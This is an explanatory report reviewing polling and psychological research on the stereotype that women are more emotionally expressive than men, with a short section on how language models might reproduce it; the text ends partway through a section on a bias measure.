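# The stereotype that women are more emotionally expressive, and whether language models reproduce it

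## What is the stereotype, and how strongly is it held?

Many people believe that women are more emotional than men. Gallup's *Americans See Women as Emotional and Affectionate, Men As More Aggressive* reports a December 2000 telephone poll in which interviewers asked 1,026 American adults whether each of ten characteristics was more true of men or of women. For "emotional", 90% answered women and 3% answered men, the widest gap of the ten. The next widest was for "affectionate", with 86% answering women and 5% men. "Aggressive" was the characteristic respondents most often attributed to men, with 68% answering men and 20% women. The share who said "emotional" was more true of women was 90% among both men and women. The question did not offer "equally true" as an answer, so respondents who saw no difference had to say so unprompted. Only 6% did so for "emotional", compared with 40% for "intelligent".

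Psychologists define a stereotype as a generalised belief about the members of a group. A stereotype may be accurate, exaggerated or false, and only measurement can settle which. Shields argues in *Speaking from the Heart* that the problem with stereotypes is how inflexibly people apply them, not necessarily their content. A good example is a remark by President Richard Nixon, quoted at the start of *Leading with their hearts?* (Brescoll, 2016), a review of research on female leaders. Nixon granted that men are erratic and emotional too, but said that women are more likely to be. He concluded from this difference in likelihood that no woman should hold any government job.

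### What "more emotional" can mean

Gallup's interviewers did not define "emotional", which can refer to at least two things. Emotional experience is what a person feels, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Emotional expression is how a person shows a feeling through their face, voice, words or actions. A man can grieve, for example, without showing it much.

Researchers disagree about whether the stereotype concerns how much emotion women feel or how much they express. Brescoll, citing LaFrance and Banaji (1992), holds that people think men and women feel the same emotions to the same extent and differ only in how much they express them. Pejičić, in *Unveiling Gendered Scripts About Basic Emotions and Their Implications*, likewise traces the perception of women as more emotional largely to their expressiveness. But when asked about feeling and expression separately, people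 have tended to give similar answers. Participants in the best-known study of the subject, by Plant, Hyde, Keltner and Devine (2000), believed that women both experienced and expressed most emotions more often than men. Durik, Hyde and colleagues (2006), in *Ethnicity and Gender Stereotypes of Emotion*, also asked about both and found broadly similar beliefs. The claim that people see a difference only in expression therefore looks too strong, although the belief may well come from expression, since nobody can observe another person's feelings directly.

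Beliefs about how much emotion women and men show are separate from beliefs about which emotions they show. Someone can think women are more emotional overall and still expect men to lose their temper more often. If a story showed its hero and heroine being emotional equally often, but made him angry and her tearful, a count of total emotion would not detect the stereotype.

People's beliefs about how others behave also differ from their beliefs about how others should behave. A display rule is a social norm about who may show which emotion, and when. Stoppard and Gunn Gruchy (1993) found that women expected bad consequences for themselves if they failed to show positive feelings towards others, while men did not. According to Brescoll, women in charge face a double bind because observers can penalise them for showing even moderate emotion, above all anger or pride, but also for showing none,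 which makes them seem cold. This disapproval of unemotional women depends on a display rule, because a purely descriptive belief would only make people surprised by them.

### Why the belief could reappear in a language model's writing

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To continue a story, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the program so that its predictions fit the training text. If the words "burst into tears" follow "she" more often than "he" in that text, a model that fits it well will give those words a higher probability after "she". Women in its stories will then cry more often than men, even though no programmer put in an opinion about women. Outright statements of the belief, such as news reports of the Gallup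 poll, can strengthen the pattern. A particular model may not show it, however, because developers usually train models further, often on people's ratings of their answers, and this can weaken or even reverse the pattern.

In this report, a model reproduces the stereotype if its text shows a difference between women and men in the stereotype's direction. It amplifies the stereotype if that difference is also larger than in a stated human reference, such as stories by human writers, and reverses it if the difference runs the other way. The difference can be in how much emotion characters get, which emotions they get, or how often a character introduced only as emotional turns out to be a woman. The outcome for a single model could vary between these measures.

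### Which emotions people assign to whom

In the first of three studies in *The Gender Stereotyping of Emotions*, Plant and colleagues asked participants how often they believed men and women experience and express 19 emotions. Participants thought women experienced and expressed most of them more often, including sadness, fear and sympathy. Anger and pride were among the exceptions, and participants thought men felt and showed these two more often. Later authors sometimes slightly overstate the result by saying that people expect more of every emotion from women except anger and pride.

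Brescoll links both anger and pride to dominance. An angry person asserts a right to object, and a proud person claims status. People evidently do not expect men to hide these emotions, so it is hard to explain the whole stereotype by an expectation that men hide their feelings.

The second study measured perception rather than stated beliefs. Participants looked at photographs of adults whose faces mixed anger and sadness, and rated how much of each emotion they saw. They rated the women as sadder and less angry than the men. This is perhaps unsurprising, since viewers have to interpret an ambiguous face. But participants rated women's faces as a mixture of anger and sadness even when the women posed unambiguous anger. The belief that anger is a male emotion can therefore change what people report seeing.

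In the third study, the researchers showed expectant parents a videotape of an infant whose expression was again ambiguous between anger and sadness. An infant has had little time to learn any display rule, so a difference between "angry boy" and "sad girl" would have to come mostly from the adult. Only men who themselves held strong stereotypes read the expression in line with the stereotype. This limits the second study's result. Nearly everyone can report the stereotype when asked, but it seems to influence only some people's judgments of a particular face, or at least a baby's face.

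### How large the belief is

Brescoll writes that beliefs about women's greater expressiveness are "oftentimes two to four times as large" as other common beliefs about how the sexes differ in personality and ability. Brescoll calculated this figure, which comes from a footnote in the same review, using the paper by Plant and colleagues for emotions and one by Diekman and Eagly (2000) for personality traits and cognitive abilities.

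The calculation uses Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the size of a difference:

*d* = (average rating of women − average rating of men) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary, so *d* expresses the gap relative to that variation. For the belief that women display more sadness than men, Brescoll reports a *d* of 2.74. If the ratings of women and of men each formed a bell curve of the same width, the two curves would overlap by only about 17%. For the belief that men are more aggressive than women, the *d* in the footnote is −.20, where the minus sign means that men were rated higher. Under the same assumption, those curves would overlap by about 92%.

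These two numbers fit poorly with the claim they illustrate, because the first is almost fourteen times the second in size. The footnote gives no other pairs, so a reader cannot tell which comparisons yield a ratio of two and which yield four. A *d* of .20 for aggression also looks oddly small beside the Gallup poll, in which Americans called men the more aggressive sex by 48 points. Different samples and rating scales may explain that, and they are also a reason not to rely on the ratio.

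Gallup's figures allow a cruder comparison, but one in which the same people answered the same question about every trait. The margin for "emotional" was 87 points, nearly twice the margin for "aggressive" and nearly four times the margin for "courageous" (23 points), so "two to four times" is a fair description of some pairs. But "affectionate" was almost level with "emotional" at 81 points, and "talkative" was not far behind at 68. The belief about emotion was the strongest in this poll and is among the strongest that people hold about the sexes.

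Fewer people draw Nixon's conclusion from the stereotype. In a 2008 survey by the National Opinion Research Center, which Brescoll cites, 25% of Americans agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women.

### How old and how widespread it is

Shields finds the stereotype in Plato's *Phaedo*, written some 2,400 years ago. When Socrates drinks the poison, his male friends weep without restraint. He reproaches them, saying he sent the women away to avoid such a scene, and the men feel ashamed at being compared with women. More recently, Shields and her students asked undergraduates to describe the most emotional person they knew, and over 80% named a woman first.

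Better data exist for the recent past. *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 nationally representative US polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents. It sorted the traits in the polls into three groups: competence (such as "intelligent"), agency (such as "ambitious" and "aggressive") and communion, which covers traits that orient a person towards others (such as "affectionate" and "compassionate"). "Emotional" belongs to the communion group. The main measure was the percentage who chose women, among respondents who saw a difference between women and men. For example, if 300 of 1,000 people say women are more ambitious, 500 say men are and 200 say they are equal, the score is 300 out of 800, or 37.5%.

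The score for communion rose from 54% in 1946 to 83% in 1989 and 97% in 2018. The 1946 poll asked about handling people well, good manners and unselfishness, so the rise doesn't show that belief in women's emotionality grew over those seven decades. "Emotional" first appeared in 1989 and then in only four more polls, in 1995, 2000, 2008 and 2018. Gallup used identical wording in 1995 and 2000, and the share choosing women as more emotional hardly changed, from 88% to 90%. The rise in communion was also no longer statistically significant when Eagly and colleagues allowed for pollsters' switch from doorstep interviews to the telephone and then to online panels.

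The safer conclusion is that the belief has not faded, although some other beliefs about the sexes have. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Eagly reports that about 86% of Americans considered men and women equally intelligent by 2018, up from 36% in 1946, according to Gallup. Eagly's explanation is that people infer traits from the roles in which they see others. Women moved into paid work in large numbers, but often into teaching, nursing and social work, and they kept most of the work at home, so observers continued to see women caring for people and to infer that they were caring by nature. This explanation fits communion as a whole better than emotion in particular, since a job such as nursing calls for considerable composure as well as warmth.

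Younger people do not seem to be abandoning the belief. In the 2000 poll, the margin for "emotional" was 95 points among adults under 30 and 77 among those 65 and over. Gallup suggested that life experience softens stereotypes, but one poll cannot separate the effect of age from that of birth year. The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll found that New Jersey residents described women as more emotional and men as more aggressive in both 2003 and 2019, although other views on gender had shifted by then.

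Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and much of the laboratory work from white Americans. However, surveys in 25 countries by the psychologist John Williams and colleagues (1999) found that people associate "emotional" and "fearful" with women and "unemotional" with men, so the general belief is not confined to the United States, though its details vary. Durik and colleagues asked members of four US ethnic groups about the stereotypes in their own group, and compared European Americans with African Americans, Hispanic Americans and Asian Americans in turn. All four groups held gender stereotypes of emotion, and European Americans drew the sharpest contrast. European Americans thought men express more pride than women, whereas African Americans reported no such difference. European Americans also thought women express much more love than men, and the gap was smaller among Hispanic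 and Asian Americans.

Many African Americans refused to take part when a European American experimenter approached them, so an African American experimenter collected all of that group's answers. Differences between the ethnic groups may therefore partly reflect who collected the answers, since people may describe their community's beliefs differently to an insider. Still, the result for pride suggests that one of the two classic exceptions, where men are thought to be more expressive, is partly a European American belief. Anyone who scores a story as stereotyped because the proud character is a man is using European Americans' version of the stereotype.

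### When children acquire it

Children show traces of the belief before they start school. In *Gender‐stereotypical attribution of fear and fearlessness in preschool children*, Kelesidou, Bonoti and colleagues (2024) tested 120 children aged three to five in the Attica region of Greece, half of them girls. In one task, children heard short stories with pictures, such as one in which Elena and Giannis are reading a book when they see a spider. For some stories they were asked which character was afraid, and for others which was *not* afraid. In a second task, the researchers gave each child a drawing of a frightened or neutral face with no sign of sex, and asked the child to complete it so that anyone could see whether it was a boy or a girl. A frightened girl or a fearless boy earned one point. Each condition had two items, so scores ran from 0 to 2, and choosing at random would give an average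 of 1.

Three-year-olds averaged 1.06 (53% stereotyped choices), four-year-olds 1.13, and five-year-olds 1.20 (60%). Only the difference between the youngest and oldest groups was statistically significant. Scores were similar for boys and girls, and for the fear and fearlessness conditions.

The researchers took the equal scores in the two conditions as support for their prediction that children stereotype both. But children guessing at random would also produce equal scores, so the evidence for a stereotype is how far the scores are from 1, the score expected from guessing. The paper reports no test of that difference, though its means and standard deviations permit a rough check. The five-year-olds' average is between five and six standard errors above 1, too far to be luck, and the three-year-olds' is only about two. The lean is therefore probably real by five and barely there at three,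 and it is slight at both ages. It is much weaker than the agreement among adults, 90% of whom told Gallup that women are the emotional sex, even though neither group could answer "both". These results also concern only one emotion, fear, and spiders and the dark are a small sample of what frightens people.

### How the belief depends on context

Poll questions about "men" and "women" name no situation, but Kelly and Hutson-Comeaux (1999) asked about over-reaction and under-reaction to emotional events and concluded that the stereotype depends on context. The usual pattern reverses for anger. *Sex Differences in Emotional Appropriateness* (2019), a research poster, summarises their result as a stereotype that men over-react to anger and women under-react. Someone with conventional beliefs might well expect a man, rather than a woman, to make a scene over an insult.

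The setting can matter even for tears, which Shields calls the quintessential sign of feminine emotionality. *The meaning of tears: Which sex seems emotional depends on the social context* (2013) compared how people interpret crying women and crying men, and its experiments found no difference in the context of relationships. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush's eyes filled with tears on Oprah Winfrey's television programme as he spoke of his wife's difficult pregnancy. Shields counts this among the ways Bush established that he was a man of real feeling, at a time when voters wanted one.

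## Do women in fact express more emotion than men?

Women express more emotion than men on average, but the difference is modest, and men may express more anger. Whether women also feel more emotion is much less certain. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Some researchers record faces, others ask people how they feel at that moment, and others ask them to remember how often they cried last month.

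### What faces show

Kring and Gordon (1998), in *Sex Differences in Emotion*, showed undergraduates emotional films and measured their outward expressions, the feelings they reported, and their skin conductance, which rises when the skin sweats. The women were more expressive than the men but did not report stronger feelings, and a second study gave the same result. According to Chentsova Dutton and Tsai (2007), the films aroused sadness, disgust, fear, anger and happiness, and women showed more emotional behaviour across all of them, including the films about anger, which people commonly believe men express more.

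Smiling is the best-studied expression. In *The Contingent Smile* (2003), LaFrance, Hecht and Paluck pooled 448 effect sizes from 162 research reports. Women and adolescent girls smiled more than men and adolescent boys (*d* = 0.41). If smiling followed a bell curve of the same width in each sex, the curves would overlap by about 84%, and a randomly chosen woman would smile more than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

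A smile is weak evidence of happiness, though, because people also smile to be polite. *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression* (2021) separately measured the raising of the mouth corners and the raising of the cheeks in happy faces. Psychologists often treat raised cheeks as a sign of enjoyment. Women raised the corners of their mouths slightly more than men did (*d* = 0.165), but women and men did not differ significantly in raising their cheeks. This result fits the explanation that women were being more polite at least as well as the explanation that they were happier.

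For other facial movements, the broadest evidence comes from McDuff, Kodra and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*. They paid people in France, Germany, the UK, the US and China to watch ten video advertisements on their own computers, with the webcam on. The analysis covered 1,862 viewers, 879 of them women. Software trained on faces that human experts had coded then searched every frame for five movements. Three of them differed significantly in how often they appeared:

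| Movement | What it often accompanies | Women's recordings | Men's recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Positive feeling | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| Inner brow raise | Sadness or fear | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Brow furrow | Anger | 19.3% | 22.0% |

Women made more facial movements overall, but both sexes raised their outer brows and turned down the corners of their mouths about equally often. Men furrowed their brows more, which matches the belief that men show more anger. However, chocolate commercials are unlikely to make people angry, and McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that viewers may have furrowed their brows in thought or confusion. Similarly, raising the inner brow at a pet food advertisement probably does not express grief.

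The pattern was fairly consistent across countries. Women smiled significantly more than men in Germany, the UK and the US. The gap was widest in the US, at nearly nine percentage points. The differences in France and China were not significant, and men did not smile significantly more in any country. Viewers in each country watched different advertisements, so comparing the size of the gap between countries means little.

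The software is a less obvious weakness. Its agreement with human coders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, differed between male and female faces by 0.086 for smiles and 0.069 for inner brow raises, but by only 0.006 for brow furrows. Smiles and inner brow raises are the two movements that women made more often than men, so uneven accuracy might have distorted those gaps. This hardly matters for smiles, because the meta-analysis found a difference in the same direction with other methods, but the inner brow result has less support.

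Wiggert, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *Gender differences in experiential and facial reactivity to approval and disapproval*, measured facial reactions with electrodes instead of cameras. Their 32 female and 26 male participants watched three-second clips of actors who looked into the camera and said something kind ("I'm proud of you"), hostile ("I hate you") or neutral ("It's 4 o'clock"). Men and women rated the clips as equally pleasant or unpleasant, but the muscle that pulls the brows together responded more distinctly in women, especially when the speaker was a man. Its activity rose step by step from kind to neutral to hostile remarks only when women watched men. Kring and Gordon also found that women reported similar feelings to men but had more responsive faces. However, the interaction between participant's sex, speaker's sex and type of remark comes from a sample of 58 people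 and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The differences are smaller still in children. *From Developmental Timing to Clinical Visibility* (2026), a narrative review, concludes from meta-analytic evidence that girls tend to show somewhat more positive emotion and more "internalising" emotion, such as sadness and anxiety, while boys show somewhat more "externalising" emotion, such as anger. The gaps are about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for a teacher to notice in a classroom. The review treats them as differences in how children express emotion, not in their capacity for it.

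### Who cries, and when

Women and men differ more consistently in crying than in any facial movement. *The Relationship of Gender Roles and Beliefs to Crying* (Sharman, Dingle and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier research in which women reported crying more often than men in at least 35 countries. The gap is particularly wide in many Western countries, where women report crying considerably more often than women in Asia, South America and parts of Africa. Infants and small children show no such difference, which appears at around age 11, mostly because boys start to cry less.

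How much the sexes differ in expressing emotion depends a great deal on the situation. Fischer and LaFrance (2015), in *What drives the smile and the tear*, review studies that asked people how likely they would be to cry in various circumstances. The difference between women and men was smallest when a loved one died and largest in conflicts, such as being yelled at or arguing with a partner, and over problems at work. Men evidently can cry, but it takes more to make them do so.

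Observers recorded most of the smiles in this literature, but nearly all the figures on crying are self-reported. Fischer and LaFrance point out that men may forget crying or be reluctant to admit it, and that men and women may count different things as crying. For example, a woman whose eyes water during a film may be more likely than a man to call it crying. They still conclude that the reported difference is robust enough to suggest a real one. That seems right, given how many countries it appears in, but the size of the real difference is unknown.

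### Whether women feel more

Women's faces might be more expressive simply because women feel more emotion. Kring and Gordon's film study is evidence against this, since the men reported feeling as much as the women. But Chentsova Dutton and Tsai describe that result as the one exception to a pattern. In other studies, such as those using emotional imagery, women reported more frequent and more intense emotions than men.

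In *Gender Differences in Emotional Response*, Deng, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed 16 film clips to 79 students at Beijing Normal University. They concluded that men often have more intense emotional experiences, while women have higher "expressivity". These terms are misleading, because the researchers used heart rate to measure "experience" and a questionnaire to measure "expressivity". The questionnaire asked students to rate how pleasant and how aroused they felt, and how much they wanted to approach or avoid the scene. The researchers did not measure facial or vocal expression, and the students had been asked to keep still.

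If self-reports are defined as measures of experience, as is more usual, the study supports nearly the opposite conclusion. Women reported more arousal than men after clips meant to provoke anger, amusement, pleasure, horror, disgust and sadness, but not surprise. They also found the horror and disgust clips more unpleasant and wanted more strongly to avoid them.

The argument that men felt more depends entirely on heart rate. Heart rate fell during emotional clips, compared with neutral ones, and it fell further in men for anger, amusement and pleasure. For anger, the average drop was about 2.5 beats a minute in men and 1.3 in women. Deng and colleagues interpret such a drop as a sign of attention and preparation for action, so the men may just have been watching more closely. Heart rate also had no significant correlation with how the students said they felt, which makes it a poor measure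 of feeling.

*Little evidence for sex or ovarian hormone influences on affective variability* (Weigard, Loviska and Beltz, 2021) studied emotional experience in daily life by surveying 142 adults in the United States every night for 75 days. Each night, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they had felt ten positive and ten negative emotions over the past 24 hours. The participants were 30 men, 28 women with natural menstrual cycles and 84 women taking one of three types of contraceptive pill.

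The researchers calculated three measures from these ratings. Volatility is the standard deviation of a person's scores. Inertia is how well one day's score predicts the next day's. Cyclicity is the longest gap, up to seven days, over which an earlier score still predicts a later one, as it would for someone whose mood improves every weekend.

Men and naturally cycling women differed little on any of these measures. In each comparison, the data were 2.1 to 3.7 times more probable if there was no sex difference than if there was one. By convention, a ratio below 3 is "anecdotal" evidence and one from 3 to 10 is "moderate", so the results favour no difference but don't establish it. If there is a difference, it is probably very small. Women on the pill were also mostly similar to the other groups, which is some evidence against the idea that hormones make women's moods unstable. The study only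 looked for cycles of up to seven days, so it could not identify a monthly one, but a strong monthly cycle would still have raised the volatility of women who were not on the pill.

None of this shows how much emotion men and women feel. Someone who rates their distress at 4 every night has a volatility of zero, and so does someone who rates it at 1. The University of Michigan nevertheless wrote in *Study shows men, women share similar emotional highs and lows* that women "are not more emotional than men". The study supports the narrower claim that young women's feelings go up and down about as much as young men's. This undermines one common version of the stereotype, that women are moody or unpredictable. The survey did not ask whether participants showed their emotions.

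### Why memory can widen the gap

Memory helps explain several of these disagreements. People who rate their reaction to a film as soon as it ends can report what they are still feeling, but people who describe last month's emotions have to reconstruct them. A woman may remember an argument clearly but not how upset she was, and fill in the missing detail from her general idea of herself, which can include the belief that women are emotional. A man may fill the same gap with the belief that men are not. Both may answer sincerely, yet their answers will differ more in the direction of the stereotype. Fischer and LaFrance cite Robinson, Johnson and Shields (1998), among others, for the claim that retrospective reports are prone to this bias.

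Researchers have measured crying by asking people how many times they cried in the last month or how likely they would be to cry in a given situation. General beliefs can influence answers to the second question more, because there is no actual event to count. In studies that included both questions, men and women differed more on the second, at least among adults.

Another possible reason for the wide gap in retrospective reports is that women remember emotional events better, which would make their later reports the more accurate ones. But better memory does not easily explain why the gap grows when people are asked about an imagined event, so stereotypes are the more convincing explanation for the gap in crying.

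Memory does not explain the whole difference, because the women in Beijing rated each clip right after it ended and still reported more arousal than the men. An immediate rating relies less on memory, but the stereotype can still influence it, since a woman who thinks of herself as easily frightened may choose a higher number after a horror film.

### How accurate the belief is

Gallup asked only about the direction of the difference, not its size, so the poll cannot show that people exaggerate. People are broadly right that women express more emotion than men.

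Comparing the *d* of 2.74 that Brescoll reports for beliefs about sadness with the 0.41 for smiling also does not show that people exaggerate almost sevenfold. The two figures concern different emotions and have different denominators. A *d* for behaviour divides by how much people differ in their behaviour, while a *d* for belief divides by how much raters differ in their opinions. If raters agreed closely that women are very slightly sadder, the *d* for belief would be enormous.

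A better test compares how people expect men and women to react to a situation with how they say they would react themselves. In research by Hess and colleagues (2000), which Fischer and LaFrance describe, participants read about events such as learning that a close friend had spread nasty rumours. One study asked what percentage of men and of women would express each of nine emotions. Another asked participants how they themselves would react. The answers followed a similar pattern in both studies. Women said they would be more likely to show sadness and fear, and men said they would show more anger and contempt. But the differences people expected between men and women were larger than the differences in their self-descriptions. Some of that excess may again arise because estimates about a whole group often vary less than answers about oneself, which makes effect sizes larger. But self-descriptions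 already lean towards the stereotype, so people could also be exaggerating the true difference by more than this comparison suggests.

The stereotype's accuracy varies with the emotion. People are right that women smile more, and probably right that they cry more. Women also seem to express more fear, but the evidence is mostly self-reports and a brow movement. The evidence on anger is the least settled. Men report more angry behaviour and furrow their brows more at advertisements, yet women were at least as expressive during Kring and Gordon's films about anger. Fischer and LaFrance suggest that women more often feel powerless in a conflict and so may cry even when anger is their main emotion, although they note that nobody had tested this. If they are right, observers who count tears as sadness will undercount angry women, which may partly explain why the evidence is unsettled. None of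 these studies of faces directly tests pride, the other emotion people associate with men.

### Why the difference exists

One explanation is that men and women follow different display rules. If so, the gap should widen when people are conscious of how their sex is expected to behave and shrink when a feeling is too strong to control. The evidence fits both predictions fairly well. *The Contingent Smile* reports larger differences in smiling where concerns about gender-appropriate behaviour were more conspicuous, and the difference in crying is smallest after a death. The rule against crying also seems to apply mainly to men. Ross and Mirowsky (1984) found that married men with traditional views about gender reported being less likely to cry when sad than other men, whereas women's reported crying depended only on how sad they were.

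This explanation fits McDuff's viewers less well, because the women smiled more than the men even though the viewers were at home and probably alone. But the viewers knew that the camera was on, and may have felt a little as if someone else were there.

A related explanation is social roles. Women have done most of the caring for others, which calls for warmth, so they learn to show it. In its simplest form, this theory predicts that men and women in the same job will express emotion alike, but the evidence tends to go against this. Simpson and Stroh (2004) found that female managers suppressed negative emotions and expressed positive ones, while male managers did the reverse. Problems at work also produce some of the largest gender differences in reported crying. The theory could still hold if people bring habits from home and childhood to work, or if colleagues expect female managers to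 be warm as well as competent. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to distinguish from display rules.

A third explanation is status. In 1977 the psychologist Nancy Henley proposed that women smile more because they have less power, much as a junior employee smiles at the boss. If so, the difference should disappear when women and men have equal power. Comparisons between countries give this idea mixed support. In a 37-country study, women's political and economic power was related to the sex difference in reported anger but not to the one in crying. Status also doesn't easily explain the wide crying gap in Western countries, where women tend to have more power than elsewhere. Sharman and colleagues describe another analysis in which women cried more often in countries where they had more power, and both sexes cried more in individualistic countries. Perhaps people cry more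 readily where crying does them less harm. Status could still explain the differences in smiling and anger, which are signals between people of different rank, even if it doesn't explain the difference in crying.

Some researchers think the difference evolved. If so, it should appear nearly everywhere, begin early in life, and be linked to hormones. The difference in crying does appear nearly everywhere, and the 37-country study concluded that biology shapes crying more than society does. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because finding no link with women's power rules out one social cause but not others, such as the widespread habit of telling boys not to cry.

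The evidence for the other two expectations is weaker. Small boys cry as much as small girls, and studies have found no connection between crying and either the menstrual cycle or a girl's first period. From an early age, parents encourage anger more in boys and sadness more in girls. An inherited difference could still emerge late, as facial hair does, and the drop in boys' crying at around 11 roughly coincides with puberty. A study of American schoolchildren found that the difference in smiling also emerges at about that age. But children follow gender rules more closely in front of other children, whose opinion matters a great deal at 11, so the timing could reflect either inheritance or social pressure.

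## How does the stereotype change the way people judge the same expression?

Women and men differ somewhat in how they express emotion, so someone who sees more sadness in women's faces than in men's may be seeing a real difference. To measure the observer's influence, researchers keep the expression the same and change only the apparent sex of the person showing it. For example, if two groups watch the same video of a child, and one is told the child is a boy and the other a girl, any reliable difference between their ratings must come from the viewers.

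Judging the same expression differently in men and women can be reasonable. If women show fear more often than men, a viewer who cannot tell whether a face is frightened or angry has some reason to guess fear for a woman. This reasoning hardly applies to infants, because baby boys cry as much as baby girls.

### One infant, two names

The classic experiment is Condry and Condry's *Sex Differences* (1976), whose procedure is described in a Danish school handout, Lectio's *Condry og Condry, Sex Differences*. In the experiment, 204 students at two New York universities, 159 of them women, watched a video of a nine-month-old encountering a teddy bear, a doll, a jack-in-the-box and an unpleasant buzzer. They rated the baby's pleasure, anger and fear. Half the questionnaires called the baby David and half Dana.

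The famous finding about emotions rests on one of the four stimuli, the jack-in-the-box. When it sprang open, students more often saw fear in Dana and anger in David. The name made little difference for the teddy bear, the doll or the buzzer.

This finding has not held up well since. FORRT's *Sex Differences*, an entry in a replication database, lists two later studies. In a partial replication by Steuer and colleagues (2010), labeling the infant a boy or a girl did not change how people rated it. Miller (2019) asked people why a baby was crying and also did not find the expected pattern, in which boys are seen as angry and girls as fearful.

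A version with an animated baby produced a different pattern. Dolan (2023), in *Study on virtual babies shows gender stereotypes can influence emotional perceptions*, reports that Araujo and colleagues showed 148 volunteers a computer-generated baby with a girl's name, a boy's name or no name. Women saw more emotion, and more pleasure, in the baby with a girl's name. Men saw more emotion, and more fear, in the baby with a boy's name and in the unnamed one, which most participants took for a boy. Araujo calls this an in-group preference. *Can gender categorization influence the perception of animated virtual humans?* (2022) found a similar pattern for charisma, with women rating the female baby highest and men the male baby.

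Adults show a similar bias when they listen to babies' cries. In research reported by PsyPost (2016), they tended to attribute low-pitched cries to boys and high-pitched cries to girls, although pitch does not differ by sex at that age. Men also heard more discomfort in a relatively low-pitched cry if they believed it came from a boy. Beliefs about a baby's sex can evidently change what adults perceive, but not reliably in the direction of the stereotype.

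### Character or circumstances

Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009), in *She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day*, tested whether observers blame a woman's emotion on her character and a man's on his situation. They showed 48 students (half of them women) 32 faces with moderate expressions of anger, fear, sadness or disgust. A sentence under each face gave a cause for the emotion, such as being yelled at by the boss or finding a rattlesnake in the house. Across participants, every sentence appeared with both women's and men's faces. After seeing each pair four times, the students saw the faces alone and quickly judged whether each person was "emotional" or "having a bad day".

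Each student made eight such judgements for every combination of sex and emotion. On average they chose "emotional" 4.07 times out of eight for women (51%) and 3.46 times for men (43%). This gap appeared for sadness, fear and anger but not for disgust. Male and female students did not differ significantly.

The students recalled the sentences paired with women's faces at least as well as those paired with men's, so they had not simply forgotten the women's reasons. When they had to pick the original face from a pair that included a more intense version, they made no more errors for women than for men, which suggests they did not remember the women's expressions as stronger.

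In a second experiment, with 46 students, half the faces were equal blends of a man's and a woman's face, with a masculine or feminine hairstyle added. Students chose "emotional" for 52% of feminine-looking faces and 45% of masculine-looking ones. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau grouped the faces by how feminine other people rated them, not by hairstyle, so the result could reflect beliefs about women or a reaction to soft features. They leave both possibilities open.

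A gap of seven or eight percentage points is modest, and the wording may have widened it. Most people associate the word "emotional" with women, so a student in a hurry could have pressed the key for it without thinking about causes. But Barrett and Bliss-Moreau describe an earlier study, Shields and Crowley (1996), that makes the causal interpretation more convincing. Participants read about someone reacting emotionally to the theft of a car, and they explained the reaction by the situation when the owner was a man and by her disposition when the owner was a woman.

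If observers do explain emotions this way, the stereotype can survive even where women and men behave alike. Suppose a man and a woman both shout after a stranger insults them. An observer who blames his shouting on the insult and hers on her nature will count her as evidence that women are emotional, but won't draw the same conclusion about men. Brescoll adds that people tend to see differences with internal causes as permanent, and so exaggerate their size and importance.

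### What the face itself contributes

Part of the effect may come from the shape of the face. Adams, Hess and Kleck (2015) point out in *The Intersection of Gender-Related Facial Appearance and Facial Displays of Emotion* that men tend to have lower, heavier brows, squarer jaws and thinner lips. Anger also lowers the brows and presses the lips together. Fear raises the brows and widens the eyes, which makes the face rounder and more like a typical woman's. A man's neutral face can therefore look slightly angry, and a woman's slightly afraid, before the viewer applies any belief about the sexes.

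Zebrowitz and colleagues tested this by training a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise emotional expressions and then giving it neutral faces. Men's faces activated its anger output more strongly, and women's faces activated its surprise output more strongly. Nobody had taught the network how women and men are supposed to behave, so the difference must come from the faces. When the researchers statistically controlled for how much the neutral faces resembled emotional expressions, people's stereotyped impressions of the faces became weaker. The resemblance could also lead emotion-reading software to make errors about men.

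In real life, facial shape is hard to separate from social role, because the people with softer faces also do most of the caring. Hess and colleagues (2010) separated the two by inventing an alien world called Deluvia, where a third gender, the caregivers, raises all the children, and men and women share the same roles. They also varied how dominant the aliens' faces looked. Participants expected more anger, disgust and contempt, and less happiness, fear and sadness, from Deluvians with dominant faces, whatever their gender. They expected more fear and sadness and less anger from caregivers, whatever their faces looked like. Being male or female made no difference in itself.

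This is good evidence that face and role can each produce the familiar expectations without the other, but weaker evidence that being male or female has no further effect on Earth. Participants had spent a lifetime learning about men and women on Earth but had no such history with Deluvians, and the experimenters had told them that Deluvian men and women lived alike.

Another way to remove the influence of facial shape is to give the same face a man's or a woman's hairstyle. Adams and colleagues report that viewers saw anger as more intense when the face had a woman's hairstyle and smiles as more intense when it had a man's, the opposite of what the stereotype would suggest. One explanation is that viewers expect women to show anger less often, so an angry woman may seem especially angry by contrast. But Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Not Only Top-Down*, cite an experiment by Plant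 and colleagues that also presented the same face as male or female, in which viewers rated the feminine version as sadder. An expectation can apparently shift a judgement towards the stereotype or away from it, and nobody has firmly established when each happens.

Zhu and colleagues found that the stereotype strongly affected judgements when viewers had very little time. Two computer-generated faces appeared for a quarter of a second beside two digits. Fifty-seven students in Beijing added up the digits and then reported either the sex or the expression (anger or fear) of one face. When both faces had the same expression, students mistook fear for anger 36% of the time on men's faces and 23% on women's. They mistook anger for fear 34% of the time on women's faces and 23% on men's. When the neighbouring face had the opposite expression, errors rose to 48% for fearful men and 49% for angry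 women, close to guessing, but hardly changed for fearful women and angry men, whose expressions fitted the stereotype.

The researchers measured bias as follows:

bias = error rate for faces that contradict the stereotype − error rate for faces that fit it

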